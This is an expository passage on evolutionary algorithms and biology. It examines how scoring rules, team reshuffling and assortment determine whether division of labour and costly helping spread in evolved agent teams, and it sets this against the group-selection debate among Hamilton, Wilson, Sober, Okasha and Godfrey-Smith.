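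The advantage is larger with five roles. A team of one flexible agent and four fixed ones is complete if the four fixed ones all have different roles, which happens 19.2 per cent of the time. That is five times the success rate of a fixed agent in an otherwise fixed population. As flexible agents spread, they land in the same team more often, and a team of only flexible agents can always be complete. The division of labour then survives reshuffling because every agent carries the rule that produces it.

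The rule must also break ties, because if two flexible agents both go to clear an unattended channel, nobody gathers. A rule such as "the nearer agent goes" solves this, provided each agent can see where the other is. Flexible agents must also be competent in every role, which may be hard when the roles require very different skills. And they must notice what is missing early enough to act on it. Where a task doesn't allow for such agents, the experimenter can change how the program breeds agents.

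### A separate population for each role

The other way around the problem is to shuffle the candidates for each position separately, as Dawkins's coach did. *Cooperative Coevolution* (Potter and De Jong, 2000) describes an architecture in which the parts of a solution evolve as cooperating species. Members of a species breed only with each other, and the program scores a part by combining it with parts from the other species and measuring how well the whole solution performs.

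The program would keep a separate population of 200 agents for each of the five roles and form each team by drawing one agent from each population. All 200 teams would then have all five roles in every generation, even though no team lasts longer than one game. Gatherers would compete to be copied only with other gatherers, and no longer with clearers.

However, someone has to decide what the roles are. Potter and De Jong wanted the parts to emerge during evolution rather than be designed by hand, and they report that pressure to improve the whole solution could prompt this in a simple string-matching task. Later researchers tried to detect which variables in a problem interact so they could put them in the same part. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies cooperative coevolution to the further training of large language models. Its method,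 CoPES, updates all of a model's weights and repeatedly divides them into new parts at random. This sometimes puts two interacting weights in the same part, which a fixed division might never do.

Drawing the two members of each pair from separate populations doesn't solve the two-gate problem. Each agent still does best by choosing the gate that most agents in the other population choose, so both populations soon settle on the same gate, which may be the worse one.

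### Preferring the safe partner

Cooperative coevolution also has its own kind of failure, relative overgeneralization, which the computer scientists Paul Wiegand, Liviu Panait and Sean Luke named and analysed in the 2000s. The populations settle on parts that do reasonably well with many partners and lose the parts of the best combination, because those do badly with the wrong partners.

The mixability table shows how this happens. If one population supplies A and the other supplies B, random pairing gives A3 an average of 4.7 and A1 only 4.0, so the program discards A1, which is half of a pair that would have scored 7. The calculation is the same for genes, where Livnat and colleagues see a benefit in variants that work in many combinations. An engineer who wants the best possible pair would consider this preference a defect.

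Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because agents that learn alongside changing partners also average over what those partners do. Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) found in *CURO* that the problem can affect both methods that learn the value of actions and methods that adjust the agent's choices directly. To counter it, they alter the rewards to create easier versions of the task and train the agents on those first.

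One direct remedy is to score an agent by its best result with several partners instead of its average. In the table, two random partners are enough to reverse the order of A1 and A3 at the start, because the better of two results averages 5.3 for A1 and 5.1 for A3. But A2 also averages 5.3, so the populations still have to settle on A1 with B1 or A2 with B2, which is the problem of the two gates again. In noisy games, scoring by the best result also rewards agents that were merely lucky once.

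*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a similar idea for learning agents. It describes relative overgeneralization as adapting too cautiously to partners whose behaviour is noisy or poorly matched. Earlier "lenient" methods gave bad results less weight in learning, so that an agent would not give up a promising action because a partner had spoiled the result. The 2025 paper derives learning rules that are optimistic in this sense and reports that they produce more reliable coordination on cooperative benchmarks than risk-neutral methods or existing optimistic ones.

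Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend almost the opposite in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They study agents that cooperate well with their training partners but fail with new ones, and attribute the failure partly to free-riding during training and partly to a lack of robustness when a partner behaves differently. Their algorithm makes agents averse to the risk that partners will deviate. They show that such agents free-ride less or not at all in collaborative games, and can reach better outcomes than standard equilibrium play.

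The right advice for an experimenter depends on how the agents will work after training. For a fixed pair, the goal should be the 7, which optimistic scoring makes more likely. But if the agents will keep meeting random partners of all three types, A3 is the better choice, with an average of 4.7 against 4.0.

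## Whether costly help can spread in randomly drawn teams

The flexible agents in the last section lost nothing by taking the missing role. But an agent that clears the orchard's channel usually collects fewer apples, so under individual credit it leaves fewer copies. This section considers a trait that helps the team but harms the agent that has it.

Suppose each of the five agents in a team picks 20 apples if nobody clears the channel. A helper spends part of the game clearing it and gives up c apples by doing so. The extra water from each helper adds b apples to the harvest, however many helpers there are, and all five members, including the helper, pick equal shares of them. The program uses individual credit, the population is large, and copies are exact. As before, results without a citation follow from arithmetic. With b = 3 and c = 1, the scores are as follows.

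| Helpers in the team | Each helper picks | Each non-helper picks | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 102 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 104 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 21.8 | 106 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 108 |
| 5 | 22.0 | – | 110 |

In every mixed team, helpers pick one fewer apple than non-helpers and so leave fewer copies. But teams with more helpers leave more copies in total. We can't tell from the table alone which effect is larger.

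### The two-level Price equation

An equation by the geneticist George Price separates the two effects. Let p be the share of helpers in the population and p_s their share in one team. Let w_s be the team's average score per member, and w̄ the average score in the population. For teams of equal size,

w̄Δp = Cov(w_s, p_s) + E(w_s Δp_s).

The first term on the right is the covariance between a team's score and its share of helpers, which is positive if teams with more helpers score higher. In the second term, Δp_s is the share of helpers among a team's copies minus the share in the team itself, and E is the average over all teams. This is the split into selection and transmission that Frank described, with teams as the units of selection.

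The between-team term is the covariance between a team's average score and p_s. The average score is 20 + (b − c)p_s, which is linear in p_s, so the covariance is b − c times the variance of p_s. If we count a helper as 1 and a non-helper as 0, the variance among agents is V = p(1 − p). The variance of p_s among random teams is V/n, as for any additive trait, so the between-team term is (b − c)V/n.

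Inside a team, helpers score c less than non-helpers, which makes w_sΔp_s equal to −c·p_s(1 − p_s). The factor p_s(1 − p_s) is the variance among teammates. Since V/n of the total variance lies between teams, an average of V(n − 1)/n remains inside them, and the within-team term is −cV(n − 1)/n. Adding the two terms gives

w̄Δp = V(b/n − c).

For n = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, selection between teams contributes +0.4V and selection within teams −0.8V, so helpers decline even though the best teams consist mostly of helpers. If helpers start at 20 per cent of the population, they fall to 19.7 per cent after one generation and to 1 per cent after about 160. The average harvest falls towards 20 apples per agent, whereas a population made up entirely of helpers would pick 22 each.

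With b = 6, the between-team term rises to 1.0V while the within-team term stays at −0.8V, so helpers slowly take over, even though they still do worse than non-helpers in every mixed team. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a group does worse in every separate comparison but better in the combined one. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes how the paradox relates to multilevel selection.

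The same condition follows more quickly from the fact that random dealing gives helpers and non-helpers the same teammates on average. If one agent in five helps, every agent can expect 0.8 helpers among its four teammates, so help from others gives neither type an advantage. The two types differ only in the effect of a helper's own help on itself, which is a loss of c and a return of b/n.

### Weak and strong altruism

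The biologist David Sloan Wilson introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" altruism for the two sides of this condition. Help is weakly altruistic if the helper ends up worse off than its teammates but better off than if it had not helped, which here means b/n > c. It is strongly altruistic if the helper would have done better by not helping, which means b/n < c. In teams of five with c = 1, the boundary is at b = 5. The boundary rises with team size, so help worth six apples is weak altruism in a team of five and strong altruism in a team of seven.

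Some biologists deny that weak altruism is altruism, because the helper gains by it. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) disagree in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, pointing out that even a weak altruist gives each partner more than it gives itself. With b = 6, a helper gains 0.2 apples from its own help, and each teammate gains 1.2.

The helper may also get nothing back. In *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) distinguish whole-group traits, which benefit everyone in the group including the actor, from other-only traits, which benefit everyone except the actor. They note that an other-only trait can only be strongly altruistic. Suppose the channel waters only the other members' trees, so the four teammates share b. Teams gain as much from a helper as before, so the between-team term is still (b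 − c)V/n. But helpers now fall behind their teammates by c + b/(n − 1), so the within-team term becomes −[c(n − 1) + b]V/n, and the two terms sum to −cV.

The benefit cancels out. With b = 6, the two terms are +1.0V and −2.0V. With b = 100, they are +19.8V and −20.8V. Both pairs sum to −1.0V, so helpers decline at the same rate, because a larger benefit increases the size of the positive and negative terms equally.

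### Hamilton and Wilson on random groups

The biologist William Hamilton derived this result in a 1975 chapter. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 13 Hamilton Speaks* recounts that Hamilton had not worked out what happens inside single groups until he came across Price's equation. Khan's commentary, also titled *Innate social aptitudes of man*, goes through the derivation. Hamilton started from a model by J. B. S. Haldane in which organisms leave their groups at maturity and form new ones at random. An altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units to the joint fitness of its n − 1 companions. Hamilton found that w̄Δp = −kpq, where q is the frequency of altruists and p that of the rest. This is −cV in the orchard's symbols.

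Wilson (1975), in *A theory of group selection*, seems more optimistic. He observed that many organisms feed, compete and escape predators in areas much smaller than the one over which they later disperse, and called the populations in these smaller areas "trait-groups". His model, reprinted in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976), describes any trait by how it changes the fitness of the individual that has it, f_d, and of each other member of the group, f_r. In a single group, the trait spreads only if f_d > f_r. If there are many groups and individuals are assigned to them at random, it spreads whenever f_d > 0, regardless of group size or how rare the trait is.

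In random groups, then, a trait spreads if it benefits its owner in absolute terms, whether or not the owner does better than its neighbours. In the orchard with a shared benefit, f_d is b/n − c, so Wilson's rule gives the condition derived above. For Hamilton's altruist, f_d is −k, so by Wilson's rule the altruist declines, as Hamilton found. The two models agree about random groups. They seemed to disagree because Hamilton's altruist gets no share of the benefit it gives, while Wilson's rule also covers traits that return some benefit to their owner.

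The result also holds when benefits don't add up linearly. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, allow any relation between the number of altruists in a group and its members' fitness. They define strong altruism as help that every altruist would do better to withhold, everything else being equal. Such help cannot persist when groups mix completely each generation because, as in the linear case, helpers and non-helpers can expect the same mix of teammates, and non-helpers do better with any given mix.

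### What changes under team credit

All of this assumed individual credit. Under team credit, a helper leaves as many copies as its teammates, so the within-team term is zero and only the between-team term remains:

w̄Δp = V(b − c)/n.

Helpers now spread whenever b exceeds c, that is, whenever help adds more to the team's total than it takes away. It no longer matters whether the helper gets a share of the benefit. The next table shows both terms for teams of five with c = 1.

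| Who shares the benefit | Credit | b | Between teams | Within teams | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Individual | 3 | +0.4V | −0.8V | −0.4V |
| All five | Individual | 6 | +1.0V | −0.8V | +0.2V |
| The other four | Individual | 6 | +1.0V | −2.0V | −1.0V |
| All five | Team | 3 | +0.4V | 0 | +0.4V |
| The other four | Team | 6 | +1.0V | 0 | +1.0V |

With b = 3, the change of credit makes the share of helpers rise from 20 to 20.3 per cent instead of falling to 19.7 per cent. The program still reshuffles the teams, and free riders like Gatherer D still leave as many copies as the helpers in their team. But free riders are in slightly worse teams on average, because a free rider's team always has at least one member who doesn't help, the free rider itself.

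In a team of 50, a helper under individual credit gets back only a fiftieth of what it produces, so help with b = 3 and c = 1 has a sum of −0.94V. Under team credit the sum is +0.04V, a tenth of its value in teams of five but still positive. As with good pickers, selection is less accurate in larger teams.

Keeping teams together has a less direct effect. The Price equation describes one round of copying, and any reshuffling happens only after that round. With b = 3 and individual credit, helpers therefore fall to 19.7 per cent in the first round even if every team's copies stay together afterwards. Staying together can help later by making teams more different from one another (a later section covers groups that last several generations before mixing). Under team credit, it can speed up the spread of helpers but isn't necessary for it. For help that adds up in this way, an experimenter should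 therefore settle whose score counts before deciding how long teams last. Griffing's theory of group selection in breeding includes a version of this contrast. Team credit does not preserve traits such as the five roles, because the reshuffle destroys the combination itself.

### When one helper is enough

A channel may need only one clearer, in which case a second adds no benefit. Suppose each of the five members gains 2 apples if at least one clears, and every clearer gives up 1 apple. Clearing is then neither weak nor strong altruism in itself, because whether a member gains by clearing depends on whether anyone else clears.

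Under individual credit, a clearer always gets 1 apple more than the basic 20. A non-clearer gets 2 more if any of its four teammates clears, and otherwise just the 20. The two do equally well when the chance of having a clearing teammate is one half, which happens when about 16 per cent of the population clears. Below that share, clearers leave more copies than non-clearers, and above it they leave fewer. Schonmann and colleagues mention such mixtures as a known result for fully mixed groups, and say that strong altruism rules them out.

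Under team credit, clearing the channel adds 10 apples to the team's total if no teammate clears it, and takes away 1 apple either way. Clearing therefore raises the expected total as long as the chance that none of an agent's four teammates clears is more than one in ten. As a result, clearers increase until they make up about 44 per cent of the population.

The average team gains 5 apples over the basic 100 in the first case and 7.2 in the second. A team with exactly one clearer would gain 9. Team credit therefore recovers more than half of the difference between 5 and 9. The rest is lost because teams are drawn at random, so some get no clearer and others get three.

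### How assortment changes the condition

Under individual credit, help can also spread if helpers meet helpers more often than chance would allow. Fletcher and Doebeli call this assortment and treat it as the basic requirement for altruism to evolve. Let e_C be the average number of helpers among a helper's teammates, and e_D the average number among a non-helper's teammates. With a shared benefit, helpers spread if

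e_C − e_D > cn/b − 1.

In random teams, e_C and e_D are equal, so the left side is zero and the condition reduces to b/n > c. With n = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, the right side of the original condition is two thirds. If one agent in five helps, helpers and non-helpers in random teams both have 0.8 helping teammates on average. The condition would be met if helpers instead averaged a little over 1.33 and non-helpers a little under 0.67.

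The same inequality can be rearranged into Hamilton's rule, which says that altruism spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit of the help and c is its cost to the giver. Biologists usually read r as the genetic relatedness between giver and receiver. Fletcher and Doebeli read it as the difference in how much help the two types receive, counting what a helper gives itself. This makes r equal to 1/n in random teams of n agents, and 1 when helpers and non-helpers are in completely separate teams. They argue that their reading covers more cases, because a helper profits from any help it receives, including help from agents that carry a different gene. In Hamilton's version where help goes only to others, assortment is measured by F, the correlation between two random members of a group. The ratio of benefit to cost, K/k, must then exceed 1/F, so no benefit is large enough when F = 0.

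Assortment can also work against helpers. Fletcher and Doebeli consider a population where every group contains exactly one helper. A designer might choose this rule for the orchard so that every channel gets some attention. Each helper then has no helping teammates, while each non-helper has one. A helper picks 20 + b/5 − c apples and a non-helper picks 20 + b/5, so helpers lose however large b is, even where random dealing would let them spread. Under team credit, all teams would score the same, so neither type would gain. The rule is safe only if the program also breeds helpers separately, as cooperative coevolution does.

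Wilson illustrates assortment with insect larvae. N females choose a site at random, and each lays e eggs there. Although the mothers are a random sample, every larva has e − 1 siblings in its group. The condition for a trait to spread falls from f_d > 0 to f_d > −(e − 1)f_r, so a trait can spread even if it causes a net loss to the larva that carries it. For the orchard, this would mean assigning copies to teams in batches. If a team of six consists of three pairs of identical agents, help that the whole team shares spreads once b exceeds 3c, compared with 6c when all six are drawn separately.

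In 1975 Wilson argued that such larvae fall outside the traditional concept of kin selection because they mix freely within the group. He added that animals are often distributed more patchily than chance would predict. But crowding alone doesn't bring helpers together with other helpers. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model of temporarily formed random groups* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) reports that others quickly corrected his suggestion that an uneven environment could favour strong altruism. Wilson himself concluded that the model allows "the routine evolution of weak altruism" and at its strongest becomes conceptually identical to kin selection.

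### Can a linked gene carry strong altruism?

Two papers, both with Mauro Santos as an author, claim that strong altruism can evolve even in random groups that last a single generation. Each changes a different part of Hamilton's model.

Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, dropped the assumption that the gene for helping is the only one that matters. They simulated 240 individuals in random groups of four. Helping lowered the helper's fitness by 0.1 units and raised its three companions' fitness by 0.2 units in total. The helping gene was in the middle of a chromosome with up to 64 other genes, each of which made a group more productive if its members carried different variants. Whenever the helping gene died out, they reintroduced it at a frequency of about 5 per cent.

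On its own, the gene disappeared in every one of more than 250,000 introductions. With 64 neighbouring genes and moderately tight linkage, meaning that neighbours usually stay together when chromosomes recombine, it took over the population in five of 8,652 introductions (0.058 per cent). With no recombination, it could persist for thousands of generations without taking over. It survived through what geneticists call hitchhiking. Its chromosome complemented the common ones, so groups containing it were diverse and productive.

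The effect is real but small. A gene with no effect on fitness, starting at the same frequency, would take over in about 5 per cent of introductions, some 86 times as often as the helping gene. In Santos and Szathmáry's equations for an infinitely large population, the helping gene always dies out, and frequent recombination removes it quickly even in a small population. After it takes over, the same chromosomes with the selfish variant can still invade. Santos and Szathmáry deny that the helping gene's success is merely the chance spread of a harmful gene, because it also requires selection for diversity within groups. But the gene spreads mainly because of that selection, and the help it gives contributes little.

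Evolved agents are more prone to hitchhiking than most animals because copying a whole network copies all its behaviours together, as in complete linkage. If the best picker in the orchard also happens to clear the channel, channel clearing can spread along with picking skill. Useless or harmful behaviours can spread in the same way.

Helping can also spread by chance without hitchhiking if the population is small enough. Jones and colleagues simulated microbes whose helpers fed 2 per cent more slowly than the rest. With plenty of nutrients, a single helper took over its population in 0.004 per cent of runs, against 0.6 per cent when helpers fed as fast as the rest. With scarce nutrients, populations shrank to about 16 selfish cells, and a single helper took over in 4.4 per cent of runs, against 5.8 per cent at equal feeding rates, so slower feeding hardly mattered. This case differs from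 Hamilton's because these populations run for many generations between mixings.

In the orchard with b = 3 and individual credit, helpers also have a disadvantage of about 2 per cent. By the standard approximation for random drift, one helper in a population of 50 agents would take over about 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a trait with no effect. In a population of 1,000, it would practically never take over. Experimenters with a few dozen agents therefore need many runs before they can conclude that selection, rather than drift, made everyone help.

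### What if every offspring needs two parents?

Fontanari and Santos change how members of a group reproduce but not the genes. In Hamilton's model, a group's total fitness determines how many offspring it produces, and each offspring has one parent, chosen from the group with probability proportional to individual fitness. In the new version, each offspring has two different members of the same group as parents and is equally likely to inherit either one's behaviour. Each helper contributes c, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared among the other members, so the orchard's b is rc.

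In groups of two, both members are parents of every offspring, so the selfish member can't leave more offspring than the helper, and help spreads whenever r > 1, or b > c. The same condition holds for team credit, for the same reason.

The change has less effect in larger groups. With four members and a cost of 0.1, relative to a fitness of 1 for an individual without help or costs, rare helpers can increase only if r exceeds 29.4. If the cost is above 0.2, rare helpers can't increase at any r, although helpers can sometimes take over if they start common enough. The thresholds rise roughly with the square of the group size. Simulations with 10,000 groups matched the equations. The model's result differs from Hamilton's only because the parents must be different individuals, and the difference disappears if one member may fill both places.

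The mathematics is correct, but it is doubtful whether this help counts as strong altruism. Take a group of four with one helper, a cost of 0.1 and r = 30. The paper assigns the helper a fitness of 0.9, less than the 1 it would have had in a group without helpers. But this fitness only sets its chance of being picked as a parent. If we count offspring and credit each parent with half, the helper leaves 1.001 and each of its companions about 1.97. The helper leaves slightly more offspring than if it had not helped, because its help makes the group much more productive and the two-parent rule reserves much of the parentage for members other than the fittest. By that count it is a weak altruist, and Wilson's condition for random groups still holds.

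An evolutionary program would have the same rule if it bred each new agent by crossing two different members of one team. Each additional required parent would bring the program closer to team credit, and if every new agent drew equally on all five members, the rule would be the same as team credit.

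## Does selection in reshuffled teams count as group selection?

When each helper provided help worth six apples and agents were scored individually, the Price equation split the increase in helpers into a gain of 1.0V from selection between teams and a loss of 0.8V from selection within them. Wilson would call the gain group selection. His critics would reply that a helper in a random team gains a net 0.2 apples by helping, so ordinary individual selection explains why helpers spread. Both descriptions give a total of +0.2V. Biologists and philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1970s, and their disagreement is only partly about terminology.

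### Organisms are reshuffled too

Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended the group description in "Reviving the Superorganism" (1989) by comparing a group of organisms with a single organism, which they treated as a group of genes.

1. A sexual organism is a temporary team of alleles, the variants of its genes. Fertilisation brings the alleles together, they survive or die together, and the production of eggs and sperm separates them again.
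2. Biologists still say that selection acts on organisms and that organisms pass on their traits. They calculate how heritable a trait is from the average effects of its alleles, taken over all the partners with which those alleles occur.
3. Suppose that insects lay their eggs at random in small pools. The larvae in a pool affect one another's survival, and the survivors then leave and mix with insects from other pools. A larva has the same relation to its pool as an allele has to its organism.
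4. Anyone who denies that selection acts on the pools, because they dissolve every generation, must therefore also deny that it acts on organisms.

The comparison between a team and a child works well for additive traits. A reshuffled pair of agents has two parent pairs. The slope of the new pair's trait on that of one parent pair is a half, and that parent pair accounts for a quarter of the variance among new pairs. The figures are the same for a child and one parent, provided that mating is random and the environment has no effect on the trait. For teams of five, the figures were a fifth and 4 per cent, so a team of five resembles one of its parent teams less than a child resembles one parent, but the difference is one of degree.

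### Effects on random teammates

Critics including Dawkins and the biologists Leonard Nunney and John Maynard Smith objected that effects on random neighbours can't change the overall frequency of a trait. In the orchard, help from random teammates gave neither type an advantage. With b = 6, a helper's four teammates gain 4.8 apples in total, but helpers would spread about as fast if those apples disappeared. Nunney concluded that group selection requires similar individuals to be grouped together more often than they would be by chance.

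The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to the alleles within an organism. Suppose an allele makes its carrier more likely to survive. The carrier has two alleles of that gene, so half the benefit goes to the other one. With random mating, the other allele is a random draw from the population, so this half of the benefit doesn't change any frequencies. If this argument rules out selection of pools, it also rules out selection of organisms and leaves only selection of alleles.

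Dawkins could accept much of this, because he regards genes as the units that selection ultimately preserves or eliminates. But he also gives organisms a special role as "vehicles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of a vehicle as a relatively discrete entity that houses replicators and works like a machine for preserving and spreading them. He needs some other difference between organisms and pools to count only organisms as vehicles.

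### Whose offspring?

Teams, like organisms, can have identifiable offspring, even though a team's survivors scatter across many new teams. The orchard program could easily list every new team that contains a copy of a member of the best old team. There would be about ten, each with a fifth of its members from that team, just as an animal's ten eggs become ten offspring, each with half its genes from another parent. In teams of 50, though, one parent team supplies only a fiftieth of each new team, and it would be strange to call the new team its offspring. There is no obvious number of parents at which the word "offspring" stops applying.

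In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from the everyday idea of reproduction, in which specific existing individuals are mainly responsible for producing a new individual of the same kind. He then shows that many organisms fit this idea badly. A lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria, can release small packets containing both partners, much as a program might copy a whole team. But the fungus can also release its own spores, which form new lichens only if they meet suitable algae. This second method is close to reshuffling, yet a biologist might still call it lichen reproduction.

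Godfrey-Smith describes a much looser partnership, in which small fish called gobies share burrows with shrimp. The fish and the shrimp each reproduce, but he thinks it a stretch to say that the pair does. The comparison with sexual organisms therefore shows only that having several parents doesn't rule out reproduction by reshuffled teams.

### Fair shares

Alleles in an organism also have less opportunity to compete than agents in a team. In meiosis, which produces eggs and sperm, the two alleles of a gene normally have equal chances of entering each egg or sperm, so an allele can do well mainly by helping the organism do well. In an orchard team under individual credit, an agent can do well by leaving the channel to someone else.

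Fair meiosis is the genetic counterpart of team credit, because under both, all members of a group leave the same expected number of copies. The objection is therefore weak against teams under team credit, but it does apply under individual credit. Meiosis can be unfair too, however. Male house mice with one copy of a chromosome variant called the t haplotype often pass it to nine in ten of their offspring instead of half, although many versions of the variant kill mice with two copies or make such males sterile. Biologists still say that selection acts on mice, even though selection within the mouse favours the variant and selection between mice opposes it.

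Wilson and Sober later used a thought experiment to show how fair shares might evolve between animals that seldom meet twice. Sterelny examines it in *The Return of the Group* (1996). Crickets feed on lilies scattered across a pond and learn to row between them in pairs, on dead leaves. Pairs that coordinate better reach more lilies. A mutant then appears that casts its partner adrift at the end of the trip. It does well with a trusting partner but badly with another mutant, because each tends to drown the other. It spreads anyway, although it makes pairs less successful. Another mutant then appears that clasps its partner on arrival, so neither can cast the other adrift. Both crickets now benefit equally from every trip, so the clasping trait spreads only through differences in success between pairs.

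Team credit gives agents a common fate, as the clasp does for crickets. Wilson and Sober count the pair of crickets as a vehicle throughout, even if a cricket rarely has the same partner twice and spends most of its life between trips. Their test is common fate, meaning that a group is a vehicle with respect to a trait if the trait affects all its members in the same way. In the orchard, the five teammates share a common fate with respect to clearing because they share the water. If one channel served two teams, the relevant group for clearing would have ten members, and the n in b/n would be 10.

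Critics find this test too generous. Sterelny notes that a beaver's fleas gain from a dam much as a lazy beaver does, so it is unclear why they should not belong to the group. Wilson's side replies that even organisms began as loose collections of cells, so a strict definition would exclude the early stages that made organisms possible. Sterelny observes that Dawkins's supporters can reply that genes had important effects before there were any vehicles, so a termite colony can be a vehicle even if the looser groups it evolved from were not. On this view, the crickets' genes for rowing could spread through their effects on two bodies without the pair being a vehicle.

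### Selected, but able to evolve?

In "How to Model Evolution" (1987), Maynard Smith distinguished units of selection from units of evolution. Entities can be units of selection if differences between them affect what survives. Units of evolution must also multiply, vary and have heredity, so that like produces like. He thought that temporary groups might be units of selection but not units of evolution, in which case they could not be expected to evolve adaptations of their own.

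Sober replied in the same volume that selection and the response to it are separate. A property can cause some groups to do better than others whether or not later groups inherit it, and heredity then determines the response. Maynard Smith's distinction allows this too, so they disagree less about the process than about how much heredity matters in deciding whether to call it group selection.

Organisms don't always pass the second test either. One copy of the sickle-cell allele gives a person some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a severe blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection brings the allele to a frequency at which it does as well on average as the usual version. At that point, people's genes still affect their chances of survival, but a parent's genetic advantage doesn't predict its children's. The pairs that needed one clearer and one gatherer reached the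 same kind of balance.

Reshuffled teams therefore have heredity for additive traits, but not for matching at the gates when north and south agents are equally common. Bourrat studies how collections of separate organisms become individuals in their own right. He argues that population structure drives these transitions, partly through its effect on heredity at the group level.

### How much like an organism is a reshuffled team?

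Godfrey-Smith replaces the question of whether a collective reproduces with three questions of degree, which concern its bottleneck, its germ line and its integration.

A bottleneck is a narrowing to one or a few founders between generations, as when a human body grows from one fertilised egg. A mutation in that egg reaches the whole body, so the body can differ from others as a unit. A reshuffled team has no bottleneck, because its five members come from five parents and a mutation in one member isn't passed to the other four. If the program founded each team from five copies of one agent, the bottleneck would be as narrow as possible, and the variance among teams would be V instead of V/5.

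A germ line is a set of parts that specialise in reproducing the whole, while the other parts do not reproduce it. Most cells in a human body leave no descendants in the next body, but the eggs and sperm carry the same genes. Under team credit, every agent leaves the same expected number of copies, so none specialises in reproduction. Under individual credit, the clearer leaves no copies while the gatherers leave many. This is not a germ line, despite a slight resemblance, because copies of a gatherer cannot produce a clearer. It would be closer to one if all five agents were copies of a flexible agent, because the gatherers would then pass on the rule for clearing.

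Integration covers the division of labour, the dependence of the parts on one another and the boundary around the whole. A reshuffled team can score well on integration during a game. An orchard team with one clearer and four gatherers has a division of labour, its gatherers need the clearer, and the program keeps outsiders away. A team of five gatherers is much less integrated.

| Criterion | Human body | Reshuffled team | Team cloned from one agent |
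|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Single cell | None | Single agent |
| Germ line | Yes | None | None, unless only some members supply copies |
| Integration | High | Low to moderate, and only during the game | The same range, but the clones can inherit rules for working together |

The low scores weaken Wilson and Sober's comparison in a way that counting parents does not. They treat an organism as a team of alleles put together by chance, but development then copies that team into billions of cells that live together and depend on one another for years, while a reshuffled team plays only one game. Selection can still act on a collective that scores zero on some of Godfrey-Smith's criteria, because the criteria are matters of degree and he uses them to describe how collectives reproduce.

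### Fast herds and herds of fast deer

A group can also succeed solely because of the traits of its individual members. The biologist George Williams pointed out in 1966 that a herd may be fast merely because it consists of fast deer. If fast deer escape predators, fast herds will lose fewer members, but each deer would have escaped just as often in another herd. Okasha calls this a cross-level byproduct in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), since the herd's trait and its fitness are associated only because selection acts on individual deer. Direct selection at the herd level requires that a trait of the herd itself affect its success.

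The Price equation doesn't separate the two. In the earlier example, agents pick the same number of apples whoever they play with. Under individual credit, an agent's teammates don't affect how many copies it leaves. But teams with better pickers still leave more copies, so the Price equation assigns a fifth of the total change (V/5) to selection between teams.

Heisler and Damuth proposed a different calculation in 1987, called contextual analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they hoped it would allow biologists to measure the importance of group selection in nature after two decades of mostly theoretical argument. It predicts each agent's score w from its own trait z and the average trait of its team, Z:

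w = α + β₁z + β₂Z.

Here β₁ is the effect of the agent's own trait when the team average is held constant, and β₂ is the effect of the team average when the agent's own trait is held constant. In random teams, the covariance between z and Z is V/n, so the total change is

w̄Δz̄ = β₁V + β₂V/n.

The second term measures group selection. For the independent pickers under individual credit, w equals z, so β₂ is zero and there is none.

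A harder case arises if every agent picks alone but the program gives each one its team's average as its score. Then w equals Z, so β₁ is zero and β₂ is 1. All the selection is group selection under both contextual analysis and the Price equation. An agent with better teammates does leave more copies, even though nobody in the orchard affected anyone else's picking. This dependence comes from the scoring rule, much as it would if a hunter spared or killed whole herds according to their average speed. We can call this selection of teams, as long as we don't take it as evidence of teamwork.

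Contextual analysis also has an awkward case. Suppose each agent scores 20 plus the difference between its harvest and its team's average. An agent that picks 25 apples then scores 25 in a team that averages 20, but only 20 in a team that averages 25. All teams have the same total score, so there is no selection between them according to the Price equation, but there is according to contextual analysis, because β₂ is −1. Biologists call such a scheme soft selection, and Okasha thought that the Price equation handled it better, since no group does better than another. The reply in defence of contextual analysis is that an agent's success depends on its team, even if the teams' totals never differ.

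The table compares these cases with the helpers from the previous section. V is the variance of the trait in question, and teams have five members. The last column gives the total change if the program sorted agents so that all members of a team had the same trait.

| Case | Price: between, within teams | Contextual: team average, own trait | Total, random teams | Total, sorted teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
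| Shared help, b = 6, c = 1, individual credit | +1.0V, −0.8V | +1.2V, −1.0V | +0.2V | +5.0V |
| Independent picking, individual credit | +0.2V, +0.8V | 0, +1.0V | +1.0V | +1.0V |
| Independent picking, team credit | +0.2V, 0 | +0.2V, 0 | +0.2V | +1.0V |
| Independent picking, scored against teammates | 0, +0.8V | −0.2V, +1.0V | +0.8V | 0 |

A third calculation, the neighbour approach, uses the average of an agent's teammates, excluding the agent itself. In random teams, an agent's trait is uncorrelated with its teammates' traits, so the part of the change attributed to teammates is zero in all four rows. This is Nunney's objection in statistical form. But the objection is limited, because a zero in random teams does not mean that teammates have no effect, since sorting the teams changes the total in three of the four rows.

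### Which disagreements matter in practice

For helpers in random teams, Wilson and Nunney disagree only about terminology. They would predict the same change for any values of b, c and n, and would agree that helpers do worse than the non-helpers in their own team. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, prove a more general equivalence between models that assign fitness to groups and models that assign it only to individuals in their social settings. They recommend switching between the two, because each can make different features of a problem easier to see. An experimenter choosing a scoring rule may find it more useful to separate selection between teams from selection within them, while someone who wants to know whether a particular mutation will spread can look at how it affects its bearer's fitness.

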